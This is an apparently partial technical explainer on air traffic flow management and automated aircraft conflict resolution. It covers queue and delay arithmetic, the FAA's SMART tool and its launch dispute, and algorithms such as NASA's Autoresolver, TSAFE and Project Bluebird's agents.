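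Even then, recognising lost capacity takes time. In the example, a healthy runway lands 10 aircraft in 15 minutes and a degraded one lands 7.5. If the 15-minute count normally has a standard deviation of 1.5, that gap is only 1.7 standard deviations. After an hour the gap is 10 landings against a standard deviation of 3, which is fairly convincing evidence of lost capacity, but by then a queue has built up.

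A system needs to predict capacity from runway closures, staff rosters, equipment faults, and forecasts of wind and cloud. Diagnosing a fault matters mainly because it helps to predict how long capacity will be reduced.

Demand is uncertain too. Airline schedules give the first estimate, flight plans refine it, and radar positions refine it again once aircraft are flying. Most of the aircraft in a forecast for the next half-hour are already in the air, but a forecast for four hours ahead includes many that are still at a gate and may leave late.

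Suppose the forecast for an hour is 38 arrivals, with a standard deviation of 4, and a capacity of 40, with a standard deviation of 5. A program that compares only the central estimates would show two spare landing slots. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference has a standard deviation of √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4, and the chance that demand exceeds capacity is about 38%. Whether to act on that chance depends on how much disruption the available measures would cause.

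### Hold, space, reroute or split

Holding a flight at its gate is cheap and safe because the aircraft burns little fuel and cannot run out in the air, but it works only for flights that have not left. A ground stop temporarily holds every departure to an airport, whereas a ground delay programme gives each flight its own later departure time.

Spacing limits the flow of aircraft that are already flying or about to join a busy route. If traffic managers require 20 miles between aircraft at 480 knots, at most 24 an hour can pass any point. Upstream controllers have to create those gaps by slowing or turning aircraft, so spacing moves work from one sector to another.

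Rerouting sends aircraft around the bottleneck. It adds flying time and may overload the sectors on the new route, so a planner has to check those sectors first. An airline might still prefer twelve more minutes in the air to an hour at the gate, especially if many passengers have connections.

Splitting or merging sectors changes capacity instead of demand. If the 63-aircraft sector were split in two, each controller would do half the original 40 seconds of work on each aircraft, but the handover between them might add 8 seconds for each. At 28 seconds per aircraft, the two controllers could handle 90 aircraft an hour, about 43% more than one controller could. At night, when traffic is light, supervisors merge sectors to free controllers. If someone calls in sick, supervisors may have to keep two sectors merged at a busy time, which lowers capacity.

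### A three-hour loss at one airport

Suppose an airport's landing capacity falls from 40 to 30 aircraft an hour for three hours, while 38 an hour are due to arrive. The queue grows by 8 aircraft an hour and reaches 24. Capacity then returns to 40 and demand drops to 30, so the queue shrinks by 10 an hour and clears in 2.4 hours.

On a graph of queue length against time, the total delay is the area of a triangle 24 aircraft high and 5.4 hours wide:

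½ × 24 × 5.4 = 64.8 aircraft-hours

About 186 aircraft arrive during those 5.4 hours, so the average delay is 21 minutes. If they land in order of arrival, the longest delay is about 38 minutes. Nearly half of the total delay occurs after the airport has recovered.

The same calculation can be written as a formula, where *d* is the hourly shortfall, *T* its duration and *r* the hourly surplus afterwards:

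Total delay = ½ × *d* × *T*² × (1 + *d*/*r*)

Because the duration is squared, a six-hour loss would cause about 259 aircraft-hours of delay, four times as much as a three-hour loss. An error in the capacity forecast also produces a proportionally larger error in the delay. If the true capacity were 28 instead of 30, or 7% lower, the three-hour loss would cause 90 aircraft-hours of delay, 39% more. Small forecasting errors can add a lot of delay at an airport that runs close to its limit, because it has little spare capacity to clear the backlog.

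### Acting on an uncertain forecast

Changing where aircraft wait cannot remove those 65 aircraft-hours of delay, because the runway's capacity limits how soon they can land. But traffic managers can move the delay from the air to the ground if they act before the flights depart. Suppose an hour of delay costs 1 unit at the gate and 3 units in the air, where aircraft burn fuel and may have to divert.

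The managers could hold enough flights on the ground to match a capacity of 30 an hour, hold fewer and deliver 34 an hour, or hold none. This example assumes that if the storm comes, the middle plan splits the delay equally between air and ground. If the storm misses and nobody cancels the holds, the costs are as follows.

| Plan | Cost if the storm comes | Cost if it misses | Average cost at a one-in-three chance |
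|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver 30 an hour | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Deliver 34 an hour | 130 | 25 | 60 |
| Hold nobody | 194 | 0 | 65 |

The partial plan is best when the chance of a storm is between about 28% and 38%, which includes the one-in-three chance here. Below that range it is better to hold no flights, and above it, to hold flights for the full loss of capacity. A forecast that gives only "storm" or "no storm" would push planners towards one of those extremes.

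Acting early can waste capacity. If the storm misses while flights are held at their gates, landing slots go unused. But if managers see that the storm has missed and release the flights after only 20 aircraft-hours of delay, holding enough flights to cover the full loss of capacity is better than holding none whenever the chance of a storm is above about 13%. A machine that updates its forecast every few minutes and releases flights promptly could therefore act on weaker evidence than one that sticks to its original plan.

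A flight from Los Angeles to New York leaves about five hours before it lands, often before forecasters can tell where a thunderstorm will form, while a flight from Boston can wait for a better forecast. Planners can therefore exempt long flights and delay short ones. This reduces the risk of holding flights needlessly but puts most of the delay on airlines that fly short routes.

### The problem as an optimisation

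A planner could do this arithmetic by hand for one runway and identical aircraft. In a national network, thousands of flights compete for many runways and sectors, and rerouting flights to relieve one sector may overload another. Mathematical optimisation can handle these interactions.

For each flight *f*, a program lists several possible plans *p*, each combining a departure time with a route. The variable *x*(*f*, *p*) is 1 if the flight follows that plan and 0 if it doesn't. The cost *c*(*f*, *p*) covers the plan's delay and extra fuel. Each runway or sector *j* can take *K*(*j*, *t*) aircraft in period *t*, and *a*(*f*, *p*, *j*, *t*) is 1 if the plan would use that runway or sector in that period, and 0 otherwise. The program then has to:

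- minimise the sum of *c*(*f*, *p*) × *x*(*f*, *p*) over all flights and plans;
- give every flight exactly one plan, so that its *x* values add up to 1;
- keep the sum of *a*(*f*, *p*, *j*, *t*) × *x*(*f*, *p*) at or below *K*(*j*, *t*) for every runway, sector and period.

Including cancellation among the plans, with a large penalty, ensures that a solution exists. Further constraints can link an aircraft's late arrival to its next departure, or let the program split a sector if enough controllers are on duty.

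With 1,000 flights and 20 plans each, there are 20,000 variables and 20 to the power of 1,000 combinations, far too many to check one by one. Solvers usually begin with an easier problem that allows fractions, as though half a flight could take each of two routes. No real schedule can cost less than the best solution to this easier problem. The solver then searches for whole-number schedules and can stop when it finds one whose cost is close enough to that limit.

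To account for uncertainty, the program can use several capacity forecasts, each with a probability, and minimise the average cost. Flights that must leave before it is clear which forecast is right get a single plan that has to work reasonably well under all of them, while later flights can have a different plan for each forecast.

### Fairness between airlines

The optimisation finds the schedule that minimises whatever measure its designers chose, and that schedule can be very unfair. In the three-hour example, the total delay is about 65 aircraft-hours in any landing order, provided that the runway never sits idle while an aircraft is waiting, so minimising total delay does not determine which flights should be late.

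Suppose two airlines each operate half the flights, with airline A carrying 180 passengers per aircraft and airline B carrying 60. If the airlines share the delay equally, passengers lose about 7,800 hours in total. A program that minimises passenger delay would reduce this to about 3,900 hours by landing all of A's flights on time and delaying only B's. B would have good reason to object, because its flights would be 42 minutes late on average.

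Designers can add a fairness rule, for instance that no airline's average delay may exceed the overall average by more than 20%. They can also make cost rise faster than delay, so that one flight's two-hour wait counts for more than two flights' one-hour waits. The second method protects individual flights from very long delays, but an airline could still get more than its share of moderate ones. Either change generally raises the total cost. How much extra cost to accept is a policy decision that whoever is accountable for the system should make openly.

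In its ground delay programmes, the FAA assigns landing slots in the order of the published schedule, with some exemptions. An airline may then swap flights among its own slots, for example to protect a flight with many connecting passengers. It can also reuse the slot of a flight it cancels. Without this rule, airlines would have a reason to hide cancellations, which would make the demand forecast less accurate.

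### SMART and its companion system

The FAA began using an AI tool for this kind of planning in September 2026. Three months earlier, it had awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the Boston start-up beat Palantir and Thales for the contract.

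The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the two systems the contract covers. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will replace the FAA's existing flow management system and be the main technology of its national Command Center. It estimates present and future traffic from flight plans, schedules and position updates, and managers will use it to adjust flights when demand exceeds capacity. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), an enhancement within FMDS, uses the same data to find congestion and suggest better routes and times, ideally before aircraft depart.

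The FAA justifies the pair by saying that it currently reacts to bottlenecks instead of predicting them. Staff often have to check several screens and spreadsheets for the weather and airport capacity. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) quotes FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford arguing that no facility could see the whole national airspace in a unified way.

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Officials hoped it would eventually predict conditions up to six months ahead, according to FLYING's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Nobody can forecast a thunderstorm that far ahead, so such early predictions would have to rely mainly on airline schedules, which can already show when too many flights are planned for the same hour.

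The FAA launched SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. In October it added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions. On 10 November it announced an extension to all en route centres, which it counted as 22 (its technician workforce plan lists 21). The Air Current reported that full implementation was due by the end of 2028.

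### Who approves a recommendation

A SMART recommendation passes through several people before an aircraft changes its route. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) and *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describe the steps inside the FAA. *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026) describes the airline's choice.

| Who | Where | Role |
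|---|---|---|
| FAA specialists | SMART centre, Washington | Analyse the data and forward a recommendation |
| Command Center staff | Warrenton, Virginia | Pass it to the facilities responsible for the airspace |
| Local managers | Each facility | Decide whether to act on it |
| The airline | Its own operations | Accept or decline the new route |
| Controllers | Their sectors | Keep the aircraft separated, as before |

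On this account, SMART only makes recommendations. A reroute does not take effect if the local manager does nothing, just as a controller can ignore the 15-degree turn. The airline's right to refuse was less clear at first. Days before the launch, airlines could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which relayed a Politico report.

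It is still unclear who decides whether to accept a suggestion. Ryan and Pope give the local decision to managers, but Hurt describes controllers as making that choice. The difference matters if a manager accepts a reroute that the controller working the sector thinks is unwise. Controllers remain responsible for separation and could presumably refuse an unsafe clearance, but it is less clear whether they could refuse a route that is merely inconvenient or adds to their workload.

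The FAA has described its goal as "zero delays at the start of the day". Its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, gives no formula for weighing one airline's delay against another's. That omission matters little while SMART mostly offers shortcuts that airlines may decline, but it would matter much more if the FAA used SMART to decide whose flights wait at the gate.

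### What 180 reroutes can show

In its November announcement, the FAA said SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Rebecca Guy, the agency's chief technology officer, later told Hurt that the national total had passed 200 and that one reroute had saved an hour. Delta Air Lines said 29 of its flights in Atlanta took SMART reroutes around weather on 4 November, and that Atlanta-area facilities had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations.

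These numbers show that SMART can produce routes that managers and airlines are willing to use, though the savings are small so far. At 10 minutes each, 180 flights saved 30 hours over 50 days, along with about 14,400 gallons of fuel. The time saved is less than half the delay from the one bad afternoon in the queue example.

The FAA gave no comparison group, so it is uncertain whether SMART caused even those savings. Controllers and airline dispatchers were already finding shortcuts and might have rerouted some of the same flights without SMART. The average also covers only flights that took a new route, and people presumably accepted those routes because they looked quicker. It leaves out any delay that a reroute caused to other aircraft by adding traffic to another sector. The result also depends on whether the FAA compared each flight's actual time with that of a similar flight or with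 the time predicted for the old route.

Guy credited better weather information for some of the benefit and said the older system often ruled out usable routes. If he is right, part of the improvement may come from bringing good data together on one screen, and simpler software might have achieved that part too.

The FAA could have settled much of this with a fairly small trial that withheld a random half of the recommendations and compared the flights' actual times. If similar flights vary with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the difference between two groups of 90 would have a standard error of about 2.2 minutes, so a true saving of 10 minutes would be clear. The trial should also have measured delays to all other flights in the region, in case the reroutes delayed them. Extending SMART region by region offered a weaker comparison between regions with and without it, but that opportunity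 ended after seven weeks, when SMART was extended nationwide.

Delta's 86% acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations were good, or that busy managers approved them without much scrutiny. To tell which, the FAA would need to know how the 50 accepted routes turned out and whether the eight rejected ones would have been worse.

### The dispute over the launch

On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress sent the FAA a letter asking it to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and several sources had told them that front-line staff learned of the launch days beforehand or not at all. They also objected to the choice of Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025.

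They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment, whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and which AI models SMART used. They also asked how well SMART performed in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage, what training staff had received, and whether controllers could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it.

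The lawmakers also asked whether the Transportation Department had classified SMART as high-impact AI and, if not, requested its written reasons. A White House budget office memorandum treats AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, and requires testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training.

The FAA's main defence was that SMART is a planning layer and that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. This answers the fear that an AI is directing aircraft, but not the questions about testing and training. Ryan and Pope both noted that the November announcement did not address those questions either. The FAA may have said more in private. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that, a week before the letter, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who had been sceptical,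 said a talk with Bedford had eased some of his worries.

The timing of the nationwide extension is harder to defend. According to the lawmakers, the FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation before nationwide deployment. Counting from 21 September, the evaluation would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the extension on day 50. The lawmakers had asked which measurements would count as success and who would make them. Good early results might justify moving faster, but only if someone had defined beforehand what counted as good.

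The controllers' union was less opposed than the lawmakers. Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, described SMART as preplanning and insisted that humans would keep separating aircraft. This matches the FAA's description of the tool, so the union and the FAA would come into conflict mainly if SMART's role grew. Hurt reported that some labour unions remained wary and warned that the modernisation should not diminish human jobs. Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics argued SMART would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems. Better routes would not have repaired Newark's telecommunications lines or trained more controllers, for example.

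On 13 November, three days after the FAA announced the nationwide extension, the telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country, and reporters asked whether SMART was to blame. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said this was impossible because SMART is not connected to the two systems that process radar data for controllers' displays. The later explanation, a router installation that went wrong, supports Duffy's answer.

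Because SMART is separate from those systems, a software fault in it cannot blank a controller's screen or send a clearance. A bad forecast could still affect safety indirectly. If SMART underestimated a storm and managers accepted its routes, a sector that could safely take 42 aircraft an hour might receive 63. The controller would probably notice and ask for the flow to be cut, but aircraft already on their way would keep arriving for some time. To estimate this risk, the FAA would need the results the lawmakers requested on severe weather and degraded data.

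## How would it find conflicts between aircraft and choose a way out?

Traffic managers limit how many aircraft reach a sector, but the sector controller still has to keep them apart. A machine doing that job would predict each aircraft's path, look for pairs that will come too close, and choose an instruction that separates them without causing trouble elsewhere. Researchers have tried to automate that choice for more than fifty years, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), but controllers still make it themselves.

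### Predicting where an aircraft will be

A trajectory predictor starts from an aircraft's position, speed and level. It adds the flight plan, the latest clearances and a wind forecast, then works out the path in small steps using a model of how that type of aircraft performs. The standard model is Eurocontrol's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA). It supplies thrust, drag and typical speeds for each type, which the predictor uses to calculate how fast the aircraft can climb or descend.

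Wind is the main source of error in predicting an aircraft's position in level flight. If the forecast headwind is wrong by 20 knots, the aircraft will be 1.75 miles from its predicted position after 5.25 minutes. A crosswind error matters less, because the autopilot steers to stay on the route. When one aircraft follows another through the same wind, their predicted positions will be wrong by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays predictable, but on crossing tracks the errors don't cancel.

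Radar cannot measure an aircraft's weight, which matters most in a climb because a heavy aircraft climbs more slowly than a light one of the same type. Pilots also take time to respond. At 480 knots, an aircraft whose crew takes 20 seconds to start a turn flies 2.7 nautical miles first. The largest prediction errors come from not knowing what the crew intends, for example when they mishear a level or start their descent later than expected. Some transponders report the level the crew has selected, so a machine can compare it with the clearance and catch a misunderstanding before the aircraft reaches the wrong level.

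Descents are especially hard to predict because procedures differ between airlines and between parts of the airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) found that BADA's predicted rate of descent for Boeing 737-800s was wrong by an average of 1,009 feet per minute over a week of real traffic. An error that size, if it lasted, would use up the whole vertical separation minimum in a minute. The researchers then corrected BADA's speed, thrust and drag using past flights through the same airspace. This cut the average error to 566 feet per minute, which would still use up the minimum in a little under two minutes.

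### Closest approach

Take two aircraft at the same level, each flying 8 nautical miles a minute, on tracks that cross at right angles. The first is 40 miles from the crossing point and the second is 44. After *t* minutes, Pythagoras gives the distance between them:

distance² = (40 − 8*t*)² + (44 − 8*t*)²

The two aircraft are closest at 5.25 minutes, when the first is 2 miles past the crossing point and the second is 2 miles short of it. They are then √8, or about 2.8, miles apart. Because that is less than 5 miles and they are at the same level, they are in conflict. They would be too close for about 44 seconds, starting 4.9 minutes from now.

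The same method works for any two aircraft flying straight at constant speed. If **r** is the position of one relative to the other and **v** is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at *t* = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ (**v** · **v**). If *t* is negative, they are already moving apart.

On these tracks, the closest approach equals the difference between the two aircraft's distances to the crossing point, divided by √2. To raise it to 5 miles, the difference has to grow from 4 miles to 7.1. Delaying the second aircraft by about 23 seconds would add the extra 3.1 miles, and slowing it by 34 knots immediately would produce that delay. The first aircraft would need a delay of about 83 seconds, because it would have to lose its 4-mile lead and then fall 7.1 miles behind. Either aircraft could instead climb or descend 1,000 feet, provided that it reaches the new level within 4.9 minutes.

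### Why the plan needs a margin

A plan that aims for exactly 5 miles of separation leaves no room for error. In *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, Paielli and Erzberger (1996) showed how to calculate the probability of a conflict. They assumed that each aircraft's prediction error follows a bell curve, and combined the two errors into a single error in relative position. The probability of a conflict is the share of the combined curve that falls inside the separation minimum.

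If each aircraft in the example has a steady speed error with a standard deviation of about 11 knots, its position along its track will be uncertain by a standard deviation of 1 mile after 5.25 minutes. If the two errors are independent, the closest approach is also uncertain by 1 mile. A prediction made three times as far ahead, with the aircraft 124 and 128 miles from the crossing point, would be uncertain by about 3 miles.

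| Planned closest approach | Delay to the second aircraft | Chance of a breach, predicted 5 minutes ahead | Chance of a breach, predicted 16 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 miles | None | 98% | 76% |
| 5 miles | 23 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 7 miles | 44 seconds | 2% | 25% |
| 10 miles | 76 seconds | Under one in a million | 5% |

If a plan aims to keep two aircraft exactly 5 miles apart, they will end up closer than that half the time, however good the forecast is. Aiming for 7 miles cuts the risk to about 2% at short range, but only to 25% at long range.

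Waiting for a better prediction makes the manoeuvre harder. To achieve 7 miles of separation, the second aircraft would have to slow by about 22 knots if it began 16 minutes ahead, but by about 63 knots if it began 5 minutes ahead, which many jets at cruising level can't do. But acting early would cause some unnecessary manoeuvres, since 24% of the conflicts predicted at 16 minutes in this example would never happen.

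The smallest probabilities in the table are the least reliable, because large prediction errors, such as those from a missed turn or an unexpected descent, are far more common than a bell curve of wind errors would predict. To account for uncertainty in the wind, a predictor can use an ensemble, a set of forecasts that covers the range of likely winds. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (2024) applies such forecasts to cruising aircraft. In the simplest version, the predictor runs once for each forecast, and if 10 of 50 runs end in a breach, the estimated risk is 20%.

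Designers also have to choose which probability to act on. Bakker, Kremer and Blom (2001), in *Geometric and probabilistic approaches towards conflict prediction*, compared a purely geometric test with three probabilistic ones. One of these used the probability of conflict and another used the probability of overlap, meaning that the aircraft would physically occupy the same space. The probability of overlap is far smaller. Controllers have to prevent breaches of separation, so the probability of conflict is the natural trigger for an instruction, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a breach would be.

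### Predicted and ensured separation

Even a wide margin between aircraft can depend on an instruction that nobody has sent yet. Controllers therefore learn a stricter standard called ensured separation, which aircraft meet only if they would stay apart without further instructions. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues describe it as the fail-safe principle behind all the techniques that UK trainees learn.

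Suppose the first aircraft is level at 31,000 feet and the second is climbing through 29,000 feet on its way to 33,000. At 2,000 feet per minute, the second would be 1,000 feet above the first after a minute and a half, long before their tracks cross, so the predicted separation is ample. But if the second aircraft is heavier than expected and climbs at only 500 feet per minute, it will be only about 600 feet above the first when the two are closest.

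A controller who wants ensured separation clears the second aircraft only to 30,000 feet and lets it continue climbing once the two have passed. Separation then doesn't depend on the climb rate or a working radio. However, the aircraft has to fly level for a few minutes at a less efficient height, and the controller has to give an extra instruction. Separation still depends on the crew stopping at the right level, so the machine has to keep monitoring the aircraft.

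This standard rules out many plans that look good in a simulation. If an automated controller plans to slow the second aircraft two minutes from now, its displayed plan will show no conflict, but the pair is unprotected until the crew receives the message. For every decision, the controller would need to check what happens if its later instructions arrive and what happens if they don't.

### Trial manoeuvres in order

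*Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM* (Erzberger, Lauderdale and Chu) describes one of the most developed designs, NASA's Advanced Airspace Concept, as a series of independent layers. Its main component, the Autoresolver, handles conflicts roughly 2 to 20 minutes ahead. A separate program supplies a list of predicted conflicts, updated about every 12 seconds and sorted by how soon separation would be lost. The Autoresolver usually waits until an en route conflict is 8 minutes away before acting, which avoids many needless manoeuvres.

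It then works through four steps:

1. Rules based on controllers' experience produce a ranked list of manoeuvres to try.
2. Formulas turn the next manoeuvre on the list into a simple path, including a return to the original route.
3. A detailed model of the aircraft "flies" that path.
4. A conflict check tests the result against all other traffic, with an extra 2 miles of horizontal margin.

If the path doesn't resolve the conflict or creates a new one, the Autoresolver rejects it and tries the next. The third step addresses Erzberger's earlier objection that older methods simplified the aircraft's motion so much that real aircraft could not fly the resulting paths accurately.

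The first version stopped searching once it found a path that resolved the conflict. Controllers and pilots in simulations wanted a choice of turns, levels and speeds, so a later version keeps searching, considers moving either aircraft, and picks the path with the least delay. That path is often a shortcut. If the flight plan has a bend, sending the aircraft straight to a later waypoint may avoid the conflict and save time.

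When there is no shortcut, the program can lengthen the route just enough to produce the required delay. The turning points that add the same distance lie on an ellipse, with the aircraft at one focus and the point where it rejoins its route at the other. In the example, the second aircraft needs a 44-second delay, or 5.9 extra miles of flight, to pass at 7 miles. It could turn 31 degrees right, fly 21 miles, turn back, and rejoin its route 8 miles before the crossing point. This takes it nearly 11 miles off its route. If another aircraft is in the way, the program can move the turning point along the ellipse and keep the same delay.

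The main strength of this method is that it checks every manoeuvre before issuing it, but it relies on accurate inputs. It does not resolve a conflict that is missing from the list, and if the wind forecast is wrong, a path that passes the check can still lead to a conflict in flight.

### A separate layer for the last two minutes

The concept includes the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE) for conflicts that the Autoresolver misses. Erzberger and Heere explain in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* why the Autoresolver can't also handle these. It starts by assuming that aircraft change heading instantly and corrects the path afterwards, but at short range the turn takes up most of the available time.

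An aircraft flying at speed *V* and banked at angle *φ* turns in a circle of radius *V*² ÷ (*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 480 knots and a 15-degree bank, the radius is about 12.5 nautical miles. At 30 degrees it is 5.8 nautical miles, still more than the separation minimum.

TSAFE considers only turns at one of two fixed bank angles followed by straight flight, so every path is an arc and a line. The closest approach can then be calculated with simple algebra, without a separate aircraft model. The program tries eight manoeuvres in which one aircraft turns left or right at either bank angle, and four in which both aircraft turn. It normally selects the smallest change of heading that keeps the two aircraft 5 miles apart. Before accepting a turn, it also checks that no nearby aircraft would come within about 6 miles in the next 3 minutes.

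Erzberger and Heere's worked case shows how quickly the options disappear. Two aircraft flying at 400 and 480 knots on perpendicular tracks are about 73 seconds from losing separation. If the faster one turns 22.5 degrees right at the gentle bank angle, they pass exactly 5 miles apart. One minute later, no turn can keep them 5 miles apart. The best remaining option is for both aircraft to bank at 30 degrees in different directions, and they still come within 4.5 miles of each other. When no maneuver can preserve the minimum, TSAFE chooses the one that keeps the aircraft farthest apart.

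The proposal lets TSAFE act alone in the last minute before separation would be lost. Two minutes before the loss, it shows the controller the turn it would send. The controller can send the turn, block it or wait. If the controller has neither sent nor blocked it with one minute left, TSAFE sends it. If this fails too, equipment on the aircraft is the last layer of protection.

TSAFE's simplicity makes it easier to verify and keeps it independent of errors in the Autoresolver's complex software. But both systems would need accurate aircraft positions. If they share a false position, as in the spoofing cases, TSAFE will repeat the Autoresolver's mistake. TSAFE also projects nearby traffic forward in a straight line, so a resolution that looked safe can fail if a third aircraft turns unexpectedly.

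### Expert rules

Hawk comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its developers interviewed controllers, studied training material and built a decision tree from what they learned. One set of rules keeps aircraft safe. A second set, applied next, is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. If two aircraft need to exchange levels, for instance, Hawk can turn both to open a gap, then climb one while descending the other.

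Such rules are quick to run and fairly easy to follow. When Hawk gives a strange instruction, a developer can trace the branch that produced it. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched Hawk treat a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a threat. The difference in speed was 12 knots, so the gap would shrink by only a mile every five minutes. The display marked the aircraft Hawk had classed as relevant, so the controllers could see the error at once.

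Hawk's main weakness is that it doesn't plan beyond its next clearance. A turn may follow the rule for one pair of aircraft and still leave the turned aircraft badly placed for the next pair. The controllers were baffled when Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading long after it could have gone back to its own navigation. Developers can fix such a case by adding another rule, but every new rule may interact with the existing ones.

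### Optimising whole plans

Falcon, also from Project Bluebird, plans each aircraft's complete path through the sector as a series of waypoints and levels. Its optimiser, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, generates a batch of random variations on a plan and scores them for safety, efficiency and whether the aircraft leaves the sector as required. It then draws the next batch closer to the best ones and learns which changes work well together.

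When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first finds the aircraft's most efficient path and identifies the traffic that would get in the way. It adds any traffic that affects those aircraft, and so on, then optimises the group as a whole. This lets it find solutions that pair-by-pair methods might miss, such as three small turns instead of one large one.

The group of aircraft can grow quickly. If each plan has five waypoints with three numbers each, one aircraft has 15 variables and a chain of eight has 120. The search may then settle on a poor answer or take too long. If a breach of separation only adds a large penalty to a plan's score, an optimiser may also accept a small breach to save fuel, so designers need to make it reject unsafe plans outright.

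Controllers also have preferences that are hard to express in a formula, such as tidy headings and familiar traffic patterns. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, argue that optimisers often produce paths that are mathematically valid but look erratic to a human. The controllers who watched Falcon liked seeing complete plans, but one said "it is a lot to interpret". A plan that a controller has to approve is of limited use if they can't absorb it in a few seconds.

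### Simulating each candidate before issuing it

Kent and colleagues' own design, Mallard, is meant to combine readable rules with thorough checking. It simplifies the problem by assuming a structured airspace, in which aircraft follow satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to each side. If two aircraft approach each other head-on, each can move to the lane on its left, which puts them 7 miles apart. Aircraft on such routes stay within 1 mile of their lane, so they remain at least 5 miles apart.

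Mallard begins with the most efficient plan for every aircraft and simulates the next hour. It repeats the simulation with different winds and slow pilot responses. To build ensured separation into the search, it also checks what would happen if every aircraft lost contact for 15 minutes. Mallard then takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the aircraft's headings, speeds and vertical movement. A ranked list gives the usual remedies for that class, such as a lane change or a descent.

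After inserting a remedy into the plans, Mallard simulates the whole sector again. If a conflict remains or a new one appears, Mallard deals with it next. If conflicts remain after three fixes, it goes back and tries another remedy. It accepts the first complete plan that passes. If nothing works, it sends the aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

Two further rules keep the plans stable. Instructions depend on events rather than clock times, for example "resume the route once the aircraft have passed", so a change in the wind doesn't spoil the plan. And once Mallard has moved an aircraft right to solve a conflict, it can't move that aircraft left until the conflict is over. Without this rule, the search could alternate between two fixes that undo each other.

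The main drawback is computing time. With five remedies for each conflict, a search three fixes deep may need 156 simulations of the sector, and more if each includes many possible winds. The depth limit also counts every fix, so the search could fail when four separate conflicts occur in the same hour, even if each were easy to resolve on its own. Kent and colleagues note that the limit can be raised, but the worst-case number of simulations would then grow fivefold with each additional fix allowed.

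The checks are also limited by the simulator's accuracy and the futures it samples. If 50 random futures contain no breach, the true chance of one could still be nearly 6%. And if the simulator uses the wrong rate of descent, the checks will approve a bad plan however many futures it runs.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning system learns by controlling simulated aircraft rather than choosing from a list of remedies. It receives a score after each step and gradually favours actions that lead to higher totals. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network this way to handle two aircraft at the same level. Every six seconds, the network could turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. A second network learned to predict the score. Training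 made actions that did better than predicted more likely, but limited how much any one update could change the first network's behaviour.

The score included penalties for leaving the route, for giving instructions too often, and for unsafe geometry. Written as a positive number, the safety penalty was:

(1 − *d*/150) × exp(−(*m*/5)²)

Here *d* is the current distance between the aircraft in miles and *m* is their predicted closest approach. In the crossing example, *d* is about 59 miles and the penalty is 0.44. A new course that raised *m* to 5 miles would halve the penalty to 0.22, and raising *m* to 7 miles would cut it to 0.09. The penalty therefore encourages the system to fix the conflict early and leave a margin. Some earlier studies penalised only actual breaches, which would let a system learn to pass at 5.1 miles by luck and good timing.

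Without the penalty for frequent instructions, the system changed headings almost constantly, which would overwhelm pilots and fill the radio frequency. The penalty led it to give turns in short bursts, and the researchers added a program that merged seven "turn right 10 degrees" commands into one "turn right 70 degrees".

A trained network can respond almost instantly and may find solutions that no expert wrote down. But the score used to train it trades goals off against each other and has no added penalty at the 5-mile separation minimum, so the network can learn to allow an occasional breach. Even the better of two trained versions lost separation once in 100 runs with only two aircraft. Developers also cannot point to the rule behind a decision. A natural remedy is to have a separate conflict check accept or reject each manoeuvre the network proposes, as the Autoresolver does with its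 own trial manoeuvres.

Many studies also make the task much easier than real control. Some allow only speed changes, and many leave out climbs and descents. A real controller can choose from well over 100 instructions for each aircraft, so a method that learns quickly with five instructions may take far longer to learn the whole job.

### Language models as controllers

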